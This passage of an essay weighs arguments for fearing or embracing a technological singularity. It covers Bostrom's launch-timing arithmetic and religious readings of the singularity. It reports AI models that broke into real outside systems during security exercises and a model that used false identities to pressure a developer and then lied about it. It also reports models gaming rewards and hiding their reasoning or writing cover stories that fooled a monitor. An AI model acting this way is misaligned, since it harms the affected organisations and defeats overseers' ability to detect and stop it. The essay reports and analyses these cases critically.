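A language model that calls a practice unethical probably knows that people would object to it, but its answer is poor evidence of what it will do in the middle of a long task. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) mentions that Claude Fable 5 found justifications for price-fixing in a business test, although it had previously described the practice as unethical.

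The same assessment describes a more ordinary way to get the goals wrong. Anthropic trained two versions of Claude Mythos 5. Only one had practised on tasks designed to teach it boundaries, such as some that Anthropic had made impossible, where the model earned a reward only by accepting failure. Employees found the other version much more usable, and the two scored about the same on the safety tests of the time, so Anthropic chose the more usable one. It now calls this choice a mistake and thinks it probably helped make Mythos 5 unusually misaligned, meaning its behaviour departed from what its makers intended.

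So the fourth premise is secure if it means only that people *may* fail, but the stronger claim that they will fail by default is less secure. When Anthropic later trained a version of Mythos 5 on more of those boundary tasks, its average score for self-serving reasoning fell from about 4.1 to 2.8 on a ten-point scale. That is progress on a fault Anthropic had not been tracking closely. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that a book with a title like Yudkowsky and Soares's ought to be filled with evidence. They have a stake in this, since critics tell them that their AI work will destroy the world, but the complaint is fair because the claim that failure is the default rests on reasoning about machines nobody has built.

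### The break-ins of 2026

Existing AI systems gave both sides something to argue about in 2026. Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models got into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. Each model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. It was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. The runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. One incident took place in January, but Anthropic didn't discover it until August.

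In July, Anthropic described the first three as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It has since withdrawn that account and now identifies two faults. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other is recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish the task.

The models went wrong in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, partly because it shared a name with the fictional company. An internal research model checked whether it was on the real internet and concluded that it was on a complete replica. It stopped when it realised its mistake, but that may have been luck, because it kept going in most reruns.

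Anthropic is most worried about Mythos 5. When separate copies of the model were shown a single result from the incident without the history, they were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. When researchers reran the episode with clearer signs that it was real, the model admitted more readily that it might do harm, but it mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

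The incidents fit both Bishop's description of artificial stupidity and Bostrom's fear of a capable machine. Opus 4.7 fits Bishop's description well, because a person hired to test a company's defences would have checked that it was the right company. Mythos 5 fits it less well, because it could read the evidence correctly when its task did not favour a different reading. It is not clear that more understanding would have helped Mythos 5, and its skill allowed its bad judgement to cause damage.

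The argument for fear requires only that a machine competently pursue the task it is given, so Bishop's claim that machines cannot form their own goals is less help against it. The claim may well be true of these models, since Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between models and no attempt to evade oversight. The models still broke into real systems, because doing so looked like a step towards the answer. Bostrom explicitly allows for machines with nothing resembling beliefs or desires, and his argument does not depend on the resentment or lust for power that Bishop's claim rules out.

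Anthropic's four cases leave out a more troubling one. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, documented 19 actions by Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in its own tests, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Semafor reports that a Claude Mythos model used false identities to pressure a human developer, then lied to people that its conduct was an innocent mistake. The model was still working on its assigned task, but it deceived people who might have stopped it, as the third premise predicts.

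In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while its successors, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. The monitoring results are less reassuring. When Anthropic ran one of its AI monitors over the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning made them look permissible. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half.

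### Losing control without an explosion

People could also lose control without any machine breaking a rule. Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts decisive risks, in which a superintelligence takes over abruptly, with accumulative ones, in which smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption pile up until society can no longer recover. In 2025 Jan Kulveit and colleagues described a related process they called gradual disempowerment.

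*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises how people would lose influence to AI. AI would replace them at work and then in economic decisions, and AI-generated material would come to dominate culture. Governments run by AI would become effective but leave little room for citizens to take part. Institutions would slowly stop serving human interests, and nobody could reverse the change. For example, a government funded by taxes from workers has a reason to keep them healthy and reasonably content, but that reason weakens if the taxes come from data centres instead.

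This version doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion, and it hardly depends on the orthogonality thesis either, since every system involved could be doing exactly what its owner asked. It also raises a difficulty for Bishop, who would keep people in the loop, because those people could end up approving decisions they no longer had the knowledge or leverage to refuse.

Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that these scenarios include only the feedback that makes matters worse. Societies notice what is happening to them and argue, organise and fight back. A future in which people became irrelevant without serious opposition would be unlike most of history. This is a good objection to the word "inevitable", which enthusiasts and pessimists both overuse. But resistance has often worked because the powerful needed the people resisting, as when a strike stops work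 they depend on. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about the economy, the opposition Jedlička expects would have to come early, while people still have that leverage.

### Doubts inside the companies

Some AI developers fear the systems they are building. In September 2026, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, writing that those who build AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Fortune (2026) quotes another researcher as saying that there is no reliable way to align AI systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". He said companies continue building them because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

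On 24 November, Mills (2026) published a broader account, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. It drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the two companies' internal debates, who said that many employees no longer believe the strongest unreleased models can be released safely. Some think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

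Mills's sources blame two things. The first is reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. It makes capable models better at gaming the rewards, including by getting round safety limits. The second is that the most advanced models now show less of the step-by-step reasoning that researchers used to read to check them. Some have reportedly hidden their reasoning or written a cover story for the monitors. If so, that goes beyond Anthropic's four cases, in which the company found no concealment.

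Outsiders cannot check these accounts, and worried employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter. Many of these employees also knew the argument for fear before they took the job, so their agreement is not entirely independent evidence for it. But they have used the models, unlike their critics. Mills also reports that no internal model yet surpasses people in virtually every field, so the trouble the employees describe began before the first premise was fully true.

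OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic, which has delayed training a new model, said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." That was true of the models that broke into Hugging Face, which were unreleased at the time.

### Where the two sides disagree

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, found little sign that optimists and pessimists about AI want different things. They used several language models to break down statements about AI risk made by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast between 2018 and early 2026. These included 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 87 were optimistic and 106 pessimistic. They then paired opposing arguments and looked for the root of each disagreement, meaning the difference that would remain if the others went away.

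About 40% of the roots of disagreement were claims about cause and effect, 26% were forecasts, 19% concerned current facts, and 11% concerned values. Only about 4% concerned definitions, so the double meaning that troubles Müller and Cannon does not divide most people.

The most common pessimistic argument was that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for humans. Optimists most often replied that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence, which denies the argument's first premise. A smaller group argued, much like Bishop, that AI lacks harmful drives because it comes from human design rather than evolution. Hardly anyone needs to dispute the orthogonality thesis to reach an optimistic conclusion.

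The study is limited because all the speakers were guests of one host, and the language models had to supply at least one unstated premise for three-quarters of the conclusions. People may also keep their values to themselves. But Koçak and colleagues note that an earlier project, which had opposing experts argue with each other for months, also traced the dispute to disagreements about forecasts and causes.

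One of their pairings contrasts the computer scientist Yann LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy, both of whom regard extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI capability to grow gradually and countermeasures to keep up, with personal AI assistants blocking hostile AIs as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because enormously complex software would have to run for a century or more without a single bug.

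No technology has ever met Yampolskiy's standard, and people fly in aircraft without such a guarantee. He answers that humanity survives a plane crash. LeCun's spam filter has a more immediate problem, since the monitor that read Mythos 5's reasoning was such a filter and let nearly everything through. Better monitors may fix that. The next few years will test LeCun's forecast of gradual progress, but nobody can safely test Yampolskiy's claim that there is no second chance.

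## The case for embrace

People who welcome AI hold at least three positions that are easy to confuse. Kurzweil and Altman expect a singularity and expect it to be good. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also expect one but think people have to make it good. Bishop welcomes useful AI because he thinks no singularity is coming. An argument for one position can count against another. For example, if Bishop is right that machines will never surpass people, no superintelligence will cure old age.

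### Expecting it to go well

Kurzweil has two main reasons for optimism. The first is the historical record, and a chapter of his 2024 book describes how literacy, poverty and much else have improved as technology advanced. The second is that he expects merging with machines to free people from, in words quoted by Kahn, "the limitations of our biological bodies and brain". The historical record is real, but it covers technologies that people operated and could switch off, so it's weak evidence about machines that design their own successors.

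Altman opens his June 2025 essay, *The Gentle Singularity*, by saying that superintelligence is close and that life is still "much less weird than it seems like it should be". His forecast relies on several feedback loops running at once. As *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* summarises them, AI improves research, that research produces better AI and robots, and these build the infrastructure for still more powerful AI. Altman expects people to get used to each new wonder quickly and to keep loving their families and swimming in lakes.

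But Altman's evidence that the singularity will be gentle comes from the very beginning of the process. If the loops work as he describes, most of the change is still ahead. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger thezvi complains that Altman is trying to persuade readers that all will be fine when "the default is for everything to be not fine".

Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) describes the thesis of Altman's essay as "AI is all upside". That is a little unfair, because Altman also expected whole classes of jobs to disappear and wanted people to solve the alignment problem before making superintelligence cheap and widely available. He has since moved closer to Amodei's position. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes Altman's response to Amodei's September essay: "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier."

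Altman has an obvious commercial interest, since his company, which he calls "a superintelligence research company", needs investors to believe in superintelligence. Kurzweil has worked at Google since 2012, but his job there does not explain his main predictions, which he published years earlier.

### Making it go well

Clark's lecture to the International Monetary Fund concentrates on AI's benefits, most of which he expects to come through science. He sees falling research productivity as a reason to want AI, because it can supply research labour that countries could never hire. Thorstad uses the same decline to argue against an intelligence explosion. Clark hopes the results will make people healthier and give them more time with those they love, and that automated laboratories will speed up work on batteries and fuel cells.

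Clark treats the benefits as conditional. His example is AI's skill at programming, which lets one person write software that once took a team but also helps people break into computers. Defenders and criminals are now racing to use it. He told the audience to expect "great wealth and potentially great peril", and to use foresight and restraint if they wanted to share in the wealth.

In early 2025, Dario Amodei told ChinaTalk, in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, that AI companies are trying to build a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", the equivalent of ten million people who could each win a Nobel Prize in any field. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. The subject is personal for him because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he himself survived a cancer that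 doctors could not have treated fifty years ago.

The same essay calls for slower progress because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. In 2023 he had thought a slowdown pointless because the models then were too simple to teach anyone much about the dangers.

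In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the chances of an AI disaster depend on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. The chances aren't fixed, as they are in a dice roll. "With the right choices," he writes, "we can make them very small." In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. I think that's right. If the risk depends on people's choices, better choices can reduce it, but it doesn't follow that any available choice makes it small.

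One company's caution also has a limited effect on the total risk. Suppose five companies each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is 9.6%, and making one company perfectly safe would lower it only to 7.8%. Amodei's answer is a "race to the top", in which rivals copy a leading company's safety practices to attract recruits and customers. He admits that this works well only if the company is near the front, and that being there speeds up everyone else.

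Anthropic began trading on the stock market on 19 November 2026, after an offering that raised a record $81 billion. In September, Karpf (2026) had argued in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's moral concerns and self-interest "are not, and cannot be, aligned", noting that he was not worried enough to delay the offering. This is a good reason not to let Amodei judge whether his company is safe enough, but it does not justify dismissing his warnings, since they invite regulation that could cost the company money.

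Bishop's position depends the least on predictions about the future, since the benefits he lists already exist. His work on SpendInsight gave him some professional stake in AI too, though a tiny one compared with Altman's or Amodei's.

### The argument that delay costs lives

About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from disease and ageing. If superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths, each day of delay would mean that many people die who could have been saved. Bostrom (2026) develops this argument in detail in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He rejects the common comparison between developing superintelligence and playing Russian roulette. He compares it instead to surgery for a patient with severe heart disease, who may die in the operation but will certainly die without it.

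The simplest version compares building superintelligence now with never building it. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. Healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries have roughly a 0.07% chance of dying each year, and a person who kept that rate for life could expect to live about 1/0.0007, or 1,400, years. Let x be the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once. Building it gives people more expected years if

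(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that x must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

The arithmetic is correct, but the 97% figure applies only to a very narrow question. The next table keeps the choice between now and never and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Highest acceptable risk of death |
|---|---|
| Every expected year counts equally | 97% |
| Each extra year of life is worth somewhat less than the one before | 93% |
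| People discount the future by 3% a year | 44% |
| AI extends life by only 20 years | 33% |
| 100 future people count for each living person, and AI doesn't lengthen their lives | 16% |

Discounting makes a large difference because most of the 1,400 years are more than a century away. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a year of life a century from now counts for only a twentieth as much as a year today.

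The 93% figure is based on a measure of caution that Bostrom takes from health economics. By that measure, someone with 40 years left to live would accept a coin flip between dying immediately and living another 103 years. Many people would refuse, so the measure probably understates how cautious they are about their own deaths.

### Waiting for a safer launch

Developers can delay launching superintelligence without abandoning it. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% today and a year of safety work would halve it. On Bostrom's assumptions, launching now would give each person an expected 1,120 years of life, while waiting a year would give about 1,230, even after allowing for those who die in the meantime.

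Bostrom derives a formula for the best time to launch. It balances the deaths during a delay against the fall in the risk from AI. The table shows the launch times it gives for people who care only about expected years.

| Fall in risk per year | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 14 years |
| 10% | Wait 8 months | Wait 9 years | Wait 14 years |
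| 50% | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 4.6 years |
| 90% | Wait 1.3 years | Wait 1.7 years | Wait 1.9 years |

The reductions in risk are proportional, so a 10% reduction lowers a 20% risk to 18%. A long wait makes sense mainly when safety work progresses at a moderate pace. If the work is very slow, waiting usually achieves too little to be worthwhile, and if it is very fast, a short wait is enough.

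These waits are probably too short. To keep the mathematics simple, Bostrom assumes that people have a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year, which gives them 40 years left on average. At that rate, about 200 million people would die each year. But his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, because most people alive today are young or middle-aged and will not die soon. If I use the actual death rate in the same calculation, the eight-month wait in the table becomes about ten years, by which time the risk has fallen to about 7%.

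Bostrom also considers models in which safety work speeds up once researchers have the finished system to study. In these models, the best plan is often to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". But a system can do harm before anyone deploys it, as in the Hugging Face break-in. A developer would also have to pause just when its rivals were catching up, and Bostrom estimates that the current leader is a small number of months ahead.

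He does not present the analysis as support for any policy. He lists many ways a pause could go wrong. For example, it could drive research into secret military programs, or let chips and algorithms improve until a sudden restart is more dangerous than steady progress would have been.

### Future people, fairness and consent

Bostrom's calculations count only people who are alive now, and he leaves future generations for later work. Including them does not always favour caution. In the 16% example, I assumed that future people would live ordinary lives either way. If AI would give them 1,400 years of life too, the acceptable risk rises back to about 95% when the choice is between building AI now and never building it.

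Future generations matter much more when delay is an option. Suppose that 1,000 people will live in the future for each person alive today, all with equally long lives. Waiting a century would deprive nearly everyone now living of the chance of a very long life, but that loss is at most a thousandth of all the life at stake. Delay would be worth it if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than about a tenth of a percentage point, as long as nothing else destroyed humanity in the meantime. Bostrom made a similar argument in 2003, that very long delays could be justified if they made extinction less likely.

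Fairness is harder to apply, because it can support either side. An 85-year-old may not survive a ten-year delay, while a healthy 20-year-old has about a 99% chance of surviving it. Poor and sick people have less to lose and more to gain from a gamble. Bostrom therefore argues that giving priority to the worst-off favours an earlier launch. But someone who thinks everybody deserves a full life of about seventy years, and that years beyond that matter much less, would give more weight to the young, who benefit from waiting. Bostrom rejects this view because he thinks people value old age less only when it brings illness and loneliness.

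Adding up years also raises a problem of fairness. A 97% chance that everybody dies, with a 3% chance that everybody lives for 1,400 years, gives the same expected average as the certain death of 97% of people while the other 3% live for 1,400 years. That average is 42 years, slightly more than the 40 that people have now. Hardly anyone would accept the second option for that gain, so the gain cannot be enough to justify the first.

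The surgery comparison also leaves out consent. A heart patient decides about her own life, whereas a company that launches a superintelligence decides for eight billion people. We would not let a surgeon operate on a thousand unwilling patients just because the average result would be good. But people dying of a disease that AI might have cured have not consented to a delay either. Since any decision imposes a risk on somebody who objects, the strongest argument is for letting governments that people can vote out decide. That is slow and gives no vote to citizens of other countries, but it is better than leaving the decision to whichever company builds a superintelligence first.

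### Lanier's objection to inevitability

Both Kurzweil's curve and the declarations of 2026 make the singularity sound like something that happens to people. Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality who works at Microsoft, has objected to this view since his essay *One Half of a Manifesto* (2000). People write the software and decide what to build and where to use it. When they describe the result as destiny, they obscure their own choices and their responsibility for them. In *There Is No A.I.*, published in The New Yorker in 2023, Lanier proposed treating AI as a tool rather than a creature, and thinking of a language model as a collaboration among the people whose writing it was trained on.

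Some of the people building AI seem to feel that they have no choice. In *Being Against Handoverism*, thezvi quotes the writer Ruxandra Teslo, who found a "feeling of inevitability and helplessness" among them and said that some want an outside force to stop them because they cannot stop by themselves. Anthropic makes a similar assumption when it justifies its own work. In a passage that Lawfare reproduces, the company calls its strategy a "calculated bet" that if powerful AI "is coming regardless", it is better to have careful developers at the front.

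Lanier's objection is strong against Kurzweil, who treats the curve almost as a law of nature. It is weaker against Anthropic, because one company cannot stop the others by stopping itself. But companies and governments can change that by agreement, as most countries did when they renounced biological weapons in 1972. Such agreements are not easy, though. The Soviet Union signed that treaty and secretly broke it.

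In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei calls the belief that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". His claim that a pause is "infeasible" could also be self-fulfilling, because if every company says that nobody else will pause, nobody will try to arrange it. Amodei also calls a pause "undesirable", and thezvi wants him to say whether he would still think so if every country took part. His answer would at least separate whether he thinks a pause is possible from whether he wants one.

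### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he said no particular incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic would use the time to improve security and alignment, and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. The company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to research how to make later models more capable.

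Anthropic's six-week delay to its big training run is a useful test of embracing AI with conditions, because a condition means little if a company never has to give anything up to meet it. Amodei calls six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the forecasters think this is slightly too low. Most of the work of making AI more capable goes on during the delay, because Anthropic's other research continues.

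The waiting rule matters more. If Anthropic kept to 14 days throughout the period of rapid progress, in the model this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei wants a law that initially sets the wait at 60 to 90 days, which Lifland expects would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five. The forecasters want a full pause, which gives them a reason to make Anthropic's delay look small, but they use the same model to praise the waiting rule, which suggests that they are not simply finding fault.

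By Bostrom's way of counting, delaying superintelligence by two or three days would lead to between 340,000 and 510,000 deaths if it would end all death the moment it arrived. That assumption is generous, since new treatments take years to test and distribute. The delay would still be worth it if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by about one in 20,000. Six weeks of serious work on alignment could plausibly do that, though nobody can measure a change so small.

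Outsiders cannot easily check whether the delay is real. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that only Anthropic knew the original start date and will decide when the work is good enough. The company disclosed the delay to investors in October as a business risk before presenting it to the public as a safety measure. Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did delay something, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk.

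Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement. Index funds had to buy the stock that day for unrelated reasons, so the rise doesn't show that investors liked the delay, but they evidently didn't regard it as a disaster. Amodei has said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. We can't infer from a delay that costs the company little whether he would keep that promise if doing so were very expensive.

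### What "fear" and "embrace" name

"Fear" and "embrace" can each refer to a feeling, a forecast or a policy. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo as writing in November, "I am scared, sad, and angry." These feelings came from a forecast that an intelligence explosion would probably happen in 2027 after all. His policy is a temporary pause in frontier research that the United States and China would agree on.

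Yet Kokotajlo wants much of what Altman wants. He told Semafor, in *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*, that his group are "not exactly de-growthers", and that people have to avoid the risks to enjoy the growth and abundance. His plan includes enough AI progress to produce unprecedented economic growth. He is frightened and expects trouble on the present course, but he hopes to embrace the technology later.

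A person can fear AI and embrace it without contradiction. Feelings can be mixed, as when a patient dreads an operation but looks forward to the years it may give her, though neither feeling is evidence of how likely either outcome is. Forecasts can be mixed too. Someone can put a 20% chance on catastrophe, 70% on enormous benefits, and 10% on something in between.

Policies that embrace AI and policies that restrict it conflict only when they concern the same system at the same time. A person can use AI translation every day, support AI drug research and still want governments to ban the training of anything more powerful. Bostrom notes that even Yudkowsky and Soares, who want a worldwide ban, seem to favour building superintelligence after a very long delay. They disagree with Altman mainly about how dangerous it would be to build it soon.

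Someone who accepts that the risk is 20%, and that a year's delay would halve it and do little harm, cannot consistently oppose the delay on the grounds that the future will be wonderful, because a wonderful future is a reason to take more care over reaching it.

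## The singularity as a religious and literary story

Many people meet the singularity in a film or novel long before they see an argument for it. A narrative is an account that orders events into a beginning, a turning point and an outcome. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* defines the term more widely, as any collection of texts, images and events that together "tell a story", whether true or invented.

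A forecast is a claim that something will happen, preferably with a date or probability so that people can check it later. An argument gives reasons for a conclusion, and anyone who rejects the conclusion has to find fault with a premise or step. A narrative doesn't need dates, probabilities or premises as long as its events fit together.

Kurzweil's work contains a forecast, an argument and a narrative. He forecasts that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029, and he uses the law of accelerating returns as a premise in his argument. In the narrative, weak and mortal bodies have always held people back, but machines will soon overtake humans, who will then merge with them and fill the universe with intelligence. The narrative also has a turning point, in 2045, which the exponential curve does not have.

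### Four hopes and four fears

In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal surveyed 300 works of fiction and nonfiction and sorted what people imagine about AI into four hopes, each paired with a fear. The table adds one work of fiction for each pair.

| Hope | Fear | Work | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immortality | Inhumanity | Charles Stross, *Accelerando* (2005) | People copy their minds into computers, and some machines use the copies as money |
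| Ease | Obsolescence | Jack Williamson, *With Folded Hands* (1947) | Robots built to serve and protect people take over all work and forbid anything risky |
| Gratification | Alienation | E. T. A. Hoffmann, *The Sandman* (1816) | A young man falls in love with Olimpia, learns that she is an automaton, goes mad and kills himself |
| Dominance | Uprising | Karel Čapek, *R.U.R.* (1920) | Governments use artificial workers as soldiers, and the workers destroy humanity |

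In *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal explain how each hope can lead to a corresponding fear. Someone who keeps altering their body to live longer may end up more machine than human. Freedom from work can become unemployment, a perfect artificial companion can make real people seem like poor company, and a weapon that gives people power over others can turn on its owners.

Each hope becomes a fear when people lose control, so the singularity can serve as the turning point in any of the four stories. Some serious arguments follow the same lines. Gradual disempowerment is a detailed version of the obsolescence story, and Good's condition that the machine be docile separates dominance from uprising.

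### Geraci's comparison with apocalyptic religion

In *When the Singularity is More Than a Literary Device*, an interview with Kurzweil, the novelist Cory Doctorow wrote that he could not tell whether the singularity was a technical belief system or a spiritual one. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, thinks it is both. Ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses, such as the Book of Revelation, promised that God would soon replace an evil world with a perfect one. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) found the same pattern in popular science books about robots and AI.

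The main books are by Kurzweil and Hans Moravec, a roboticist who by 1978 was writing about copying human minds into machines. The table combines features from two papers, Geraci's *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010) and Geraci and Robinson's *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (2019).

| Feature | Ancient apocalypses | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
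| A divided world | Good against evil | Mind against body, machine against biology |
| Alienation | Good people suffer, and sin taints everyone | Brains learn slowly, forget quickly and die |
| A certain rescue, coming soon | God has planned it | Evolution and technology make it inevitable |
| A new world | A heavenly kingdom | A universe of computation, Moravec's "Mind Fire" |
| New bodies | Glorified, angelic bodies | Minds uploaded into machines |
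| Return of the dead | Resurrection | Simulations so exact that they count as the person |
| Two stages | Jesus reigns on Earth for a thousand years before the New Jerusalem | Technology creates a paradise on Earth before biological life gives way |

The match is close, and Kurzweil hardly hides it, since he has called the work a "spiritual quest" and written of the need for a new religion. But his future lacks an important feature of Revelation, the final judgment that separates the saved from the damned, so nobody has to be good to enter it. The writers also disagree about whether people will keep their bodies. Kevin Warwick, whom Geraci includes in the group, expects people to keep theirs and add computers to their brains, which is closer to the merger Kurzweil described in 2024.

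Geraci also claims that these beliefs result from the Jewish and Christian background of Western culture. His main evidence is a contrast with Japan, where Shinto and Buddhist ideas have encouraged a friendlier view of robots. A comparison with one country is weak evidence, because Japan differs from the United States in many other ways. Geraci himself says that scholars have no idea how India's religions, for example, might affect robotics there.

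### Gray's version

The philosopher John Gray finds other precursors to the story. In a New York Review of Books review of a health manual that Kurzweil co-wrote, he points to the Gnostics, some of whom saw humans as souls condemned to live in a dark material world. Another precursor is J. D. Bernal, a Marxist crystallographer who suggested in 1929 that humanity might eventually turn entirely into light. The Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin expected the universe to become a single self-aware being at what he called the Omega Point.

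Gray's book *The Immortalization Commission* begins with educated Victorians and Edwardians who held séances to prove that people survive death. According to Theos' *The Immortalization Commission by John Gray* (2011), Gray's argument is that people want to live forever and turn to science if religion no longer offers a credible way to do so.

Gray says these likenesses do not by themselves invalidate Kurzweil's arguments. One of his two further objections is that evolution in Darwin's theory has no goal, whereas Kurzweil wrote that "evolution moves inexorably toward this conception of God". Gray is right, and this undermines Kurzweil's claim that the universe has a purpose. It does not affect Kurzweil's forecast, because computers can keep improving in a universe without a purpose.

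The other objection is that a file containing everything in a person's brain is not that person. Anyone thinking of being uploaded should worry about this, but it doesn't affect whether machines will surpass people.

### The charge of faith

In *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, Selmer and Alexander Bringsjord (2011) more directly accuse believers in the singularity of fideism, the view that people should believe some important things without evidence, or even against it. The Bringsjords allow three possible grounds for believing in something momentous that nobody can see: a proof or other deductive argument, direct perception, or faith. They think the arguments for the singularity fail, and nobody has perceived one, which leaves faith as the only ground.

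They add that observation counts against the singularity, because a sharp toddler "makes a mockery of" any machine that tries to hold a conversation. That was a fair description of machines in 2011, but language models now converse better than a toddler. By the same reasoning, observation now gives the singularity some support.

The three categories also leave out beliefs based on incomplete evidence, which include most reasonable beliefs about the future. A doctor who expects a patient to survive cancer cannot prove it or see the future, but she has records of similar patients. Li and colleagues' estimate of a 74% chance that the returns ratio is above 1 is weak evidence of the same kind, but acting on it is not faith.

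The Bringsjords have also argued that human minds might be able to compute things no ordinary computer can, so nobody can be certain that AI will reach the human level. That is true, but Chalmers's argument is interesting even if its premises are only probable.

Vinge wrote in reply that pure rationalism is not much use outside mathematics, and that people planning for an uncertain future have to consider several scenarios and watch for signs of each. He did not mind if some enthusiasts relied on faith. Without it, he thought, entrepreneurs would fail less often, but the world would lose or postpone many good inventions.

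### The movement

In 1991 Mark Plus, one of the Extropians, coined the word "singularitarian" for someone who believes in the singularity. It later meant someone who tries to bring it about. Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 and wrote principles for singularitarians, which described the singularity as a secular, non-mystical event. He at first wanted to bring it about sooner, but within eight months he had begun to worry that a superintelligence would not automatically be benevolent.

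The institute helped organise the first Singularity Summit at Stanford University in 2006, and the conference took place every year until 2012. Unlike a typical religious revival meeting, the first summit included a doubter, Douglas Hofstadter, who spoke there as Kurzweil did but doubted Kurzweil's forecasts.

Kurzweil and Peter Diamandis, the head of the X Prize Foundation, started Singularity University, which opened in 2009 on a NASA campus in California with money from Google and several entrepreneurs. It offered nine-week courses for graduates and ten-day courses for executives, with Kurzweil's books as textbooks. More than 1,200 people applied for the 40 places on the first graduate course. Geraci calls the university the most dramatic proof of how powerful apocalyptic ideas about AI had become. But its ten subjects included energy, medicine, law and finance, which students could study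 without believing they would become immortal.

At the end of 2012, the institute sold the summit and the Singularity Institute name to Singularity University, and soon renamed itself MIRI. The two organisations had by then diverged widely. Singularity University taught executives how to profit from accelerating technology, while MIRI's leaders later argued for a worldwide ban on superintelligence.

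Whether any of this amounts to a religion depends on the definition. Geraci uses the historian David Chidester's, which defines religion as the negotiation of what it means to be human in relation to the superhuman and the subhuman. This is broad enough to include works not usually considered religious, such as many superhero comics. In *Technological Singularity as Religious Ideology*, Lincoln Cannon (2011) says that the singularity is not a religion but is compatible with religious views. Cannon has a stake in that compatibility, having helped found an association of Mormons who want to use technology to overcome human limits.

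### What the resemblance can show

A claim can resemble a religious prophecy and still be true. Kenyon Review's *About the "Singularity"* (2013) argues that asking whether Kurzweil's prediction is accurate misunderstands prophecy, which reveals what people think about human nature and its potential. It adds that not even H. G. Wells could have foreseen in 1914 the century that followed.

In 1914 H. G. Wells published *The World Set Free*, a novel in which atomic bombs destroy the great cities and the survivors found a peaceful world state. The plot follows the religious pattern of an apocalypse followed by a new kingdom. Atomic bombs became real 31 years later, but there is still no world state. Readers would have been wrong either to dismiss the whole book because of its religious shape or to believe all of it.

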